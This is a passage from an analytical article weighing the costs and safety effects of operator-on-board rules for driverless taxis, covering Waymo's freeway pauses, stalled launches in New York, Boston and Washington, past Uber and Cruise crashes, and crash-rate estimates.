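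The last row assumes that one ride in ten during those three hours would use a street beside a school and that the taxi would have no other route. Many taxis would have one, so the real loss might be even smaller, although detours would add miles and put more traffic on neighbouring streets. Closing only these streets to the taxis would keep them away from the queue at the school gate, with a small fraction of the loss from closing the whole city, but they would still encounter school buses, which stop all over a district.

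A city could also allow the cars at those hours if they had a monitor on board. At the earlier rate, this would add about $15 to each affected ride. The company would have to staff two short shifts a day.

The pause in Waymo's freeway service in summer 2026 is an example of closing one kind of road. Hubbard calculates that Waymo's California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 13% below April's peak of 330,400. They rose to 357,000 in September, after freeway service had begun to return. Summer holidays may explain part of the fall, and the company was also adding cars. Still, losing every freeway seems to have reduced Waymo's rides by at most about an eighth.

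### Cities still waiting for a launch

A rule requiring a person on board is one of many reasons a city can lack driverless taxis, and New York is the clearest example. *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that New York requires a driver behind the wheel. Tesla sells rides in Cybercabs that have no steering wheel in six cities in Texas and Florida, but the cars it is testing in New York have a wheel and a driver. The requirement can therefore change the vehicle as well as the staffing.

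Waymo got a six-month testing permit in New York in 2025. In February 2026 the state's governor withdrew a proposal to allow more automated vehicles outside the city. By June, Sayers (2026), in *New York City Is Keeping Waymo Off Its Streets For Now*, did not expect the service to arrive for some time. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, blames opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions. The driver requirement is the legal barrier, and political opposition keeps it in place. Nobody knows when Waymo would have been ready to launch without the requirement, so the length of the delay it has caused can't be determined.

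In Boston, the operator requirement is still a proposal, and state law already prevents a driverless service. In The Daily Upside's *Will Boston Wage War on Waymo?*, Morningstar analyst Seth Goldstein said Tesla might skip the city if it required an operator, but that Boston may already have been low on Tesla's list because of its winters. Snow doesn't necessarily rule a city out, since Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026, though it had not yet carried the public through a winter there.

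The permit process in the Boston draft requires a study of jobs first, which could delay even a company willing to pay for operators by a year.

Minneapolis has no paid service either, but its monitor rule never took effect. Waymo began testing there in November 2025 with fewer than ten cars, and the state has not settled the legal position. On 12 November 2026, a council committee in Washington, D.C., killed a bill to allow driverless taxis, according to *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026). *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) describes a debate about lost jobs and public safety. The immediate obstacle in Washington is the lack of a law that permits the service.

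More cities may follow. Drivers' unions rallied against Waymo in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in October 2026, and several groups warned a city committee about economic and safety risks (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*).

An operator rule doesn't always prevent a launch. Claims Journal reported that when Tesla started its ride service, Austin let it put the operator in the passenger seat, while San Francisco required the operator to be behind the wheel. Tesla operated in both cities. The rule cost Tesla less than it would cost Waymo because Tesla was a newcomer with a small fleet and still relied on its operators.

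Meanwhile, Waymo (2026) announced in February that it served six American metropolitan areas and was preparing for over 20 more cities, including Tokyo and London. By September it served 13 areas. Malik Ahmed Khan, another Morningstar analyst, expected companies to give cities with barriers lower priority and return once residents had tried the cars elsewhere. So far, these barriers seem to have affected the order of Waymo's expansion more than its overall pace.

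### How long a fault stops the service

Engineering oversight adds no wage to each ride, and its fixed costs per ride fall as a fleet grows. If tests, audits and outside reviews cost $50 million a year, they would add $2.40 to each ride at February's volume, but only 36 cents with 20,000 equally busy cars. A monitor would still add $15 a ride in the larger fleet.

The larger cost may come when a fault forces the company to suspend service. The school bus recall did not interrupt service, because the company had already updated the cars. With the freeway recall, however, public freeway service stopped for about ten weeks.

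Waymo's freeway service stopped again on 11 November 2026, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways after more of them had driven into construction zones. The department called the operation "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The repeated incidents suggest that June's software update had not fully worked.

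The order covered only California, but within a week Waymo had stopped freeway rides everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists the five areas affected: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) adds that the company would continue testing with trained specialists in the cars. In effect, the cars needed a person on board only on freeways and only while engineers worked on the fault, which is much cheaper than putting a monitor in every car on every street.

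Serious crashes have caused longer interruptions. After its test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018, Uber kept its automated cars off public roads for about nine months, and sold its self-driving business less than three years after the crash. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and the company stopped its driverless service nationwide. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

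### Whether delay costs lives

People who oppose an operator rule on safety grounds argue that it leaves passengers with more dangerous human drivers for longer. The harm is the miles driverless cars would have taken over, multiplied by the difference between the human and driverless crash rates.

A 200-car service would cover about 14 million miles a year if each car drove as much as the average Waymo car did in February. If Waymo's crash record held in the new city, delaying the service by a year would lead to about 43 more injury crashes, three of which would involve a serious injury or death. At the national average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers covering that distance each year would cause about one death every six years, so the service could prevent at most that many.

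For the planned fleet of 20,000, the same calculation gives about 4,300 injury crashes, 280 of them serious. Human drivers would cause about 17 deaths a year over the same distance, a small part of the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year. The evidence is much better for serious injuries than for deaths.

These estimates need several corrections. A passenger who cannot get a Waymo may take an ordinary taxi, so professional drivers are a better comparison than the average motorist. *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) describes a Hunter College team's comparison of Waymo with New York's for-hire vehicles. The team first reported that Waymo's cars were less safe, then withdrew that report after the company pointed out serious flaws. The revised version found that Waymo's cars had 62% fewer injury crashes and 87% fewer crashes with a serious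 injury or death. Waymo has no driverless service in New York, so the two sets of vehicles drove on different streets. The favourable result is still notable because the team's leader, former traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, is a prominent sceptic.

Empty miles also reduce the safety benefit. A fleet with 47.9% of its miles empty drives about 1.9 miles for every mile with a passenger. If the passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, an injury crash rate that is 82% lower per mile is only about 65% lower per passenger mile. The benefit might be smaller still if some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus.

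Delay in one city may also leave the total number of driverless miles almost unchanged. As long as Waymo has too few cars to serve every city open to it, a car it can't use in Boston can work in Tampa, which gets the safety benefit instead. This would no longer hold if many large cities closed to driverless cars at once, or if Waymo already had more cars than its current cities needed. Hubbard thinks a fleet growing ahead of demand may explain some of the increase in empty miles.

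The argument for going slowly is that an early, serious crash could delay the technology longer than a cautious rule would. Suppose an operator rule delays driverless service by one year and a serious crash would delay it by five. The rule then saves time on average only if it reduces the chance of such a crash by more than 20 percentage points. If the crash would instead cause a nine-month pause, like Uber's, the rule could not save time even if it made the crash impossible.

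Those who favour delay need to know how likely such a crash is, how much the rule would reduce that chance, and whether the setback would affect one company or all of them. Waymo continued to carry passengers in San Francisco after Cruise stopped, so one company's crash does not necessarily halt the others. Those who oppose delay need to know the death and serious injury rates of the drivers passengers would use instead, and how many driverless miles the rule would remove.

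The two crashes also give conflicting evidence about whether having an operator on board helps. The operator in Uber's car was looking at a phone. Cruise's car had no operator, and one might well have realised that a woman was trapped underneath and kept the car still.
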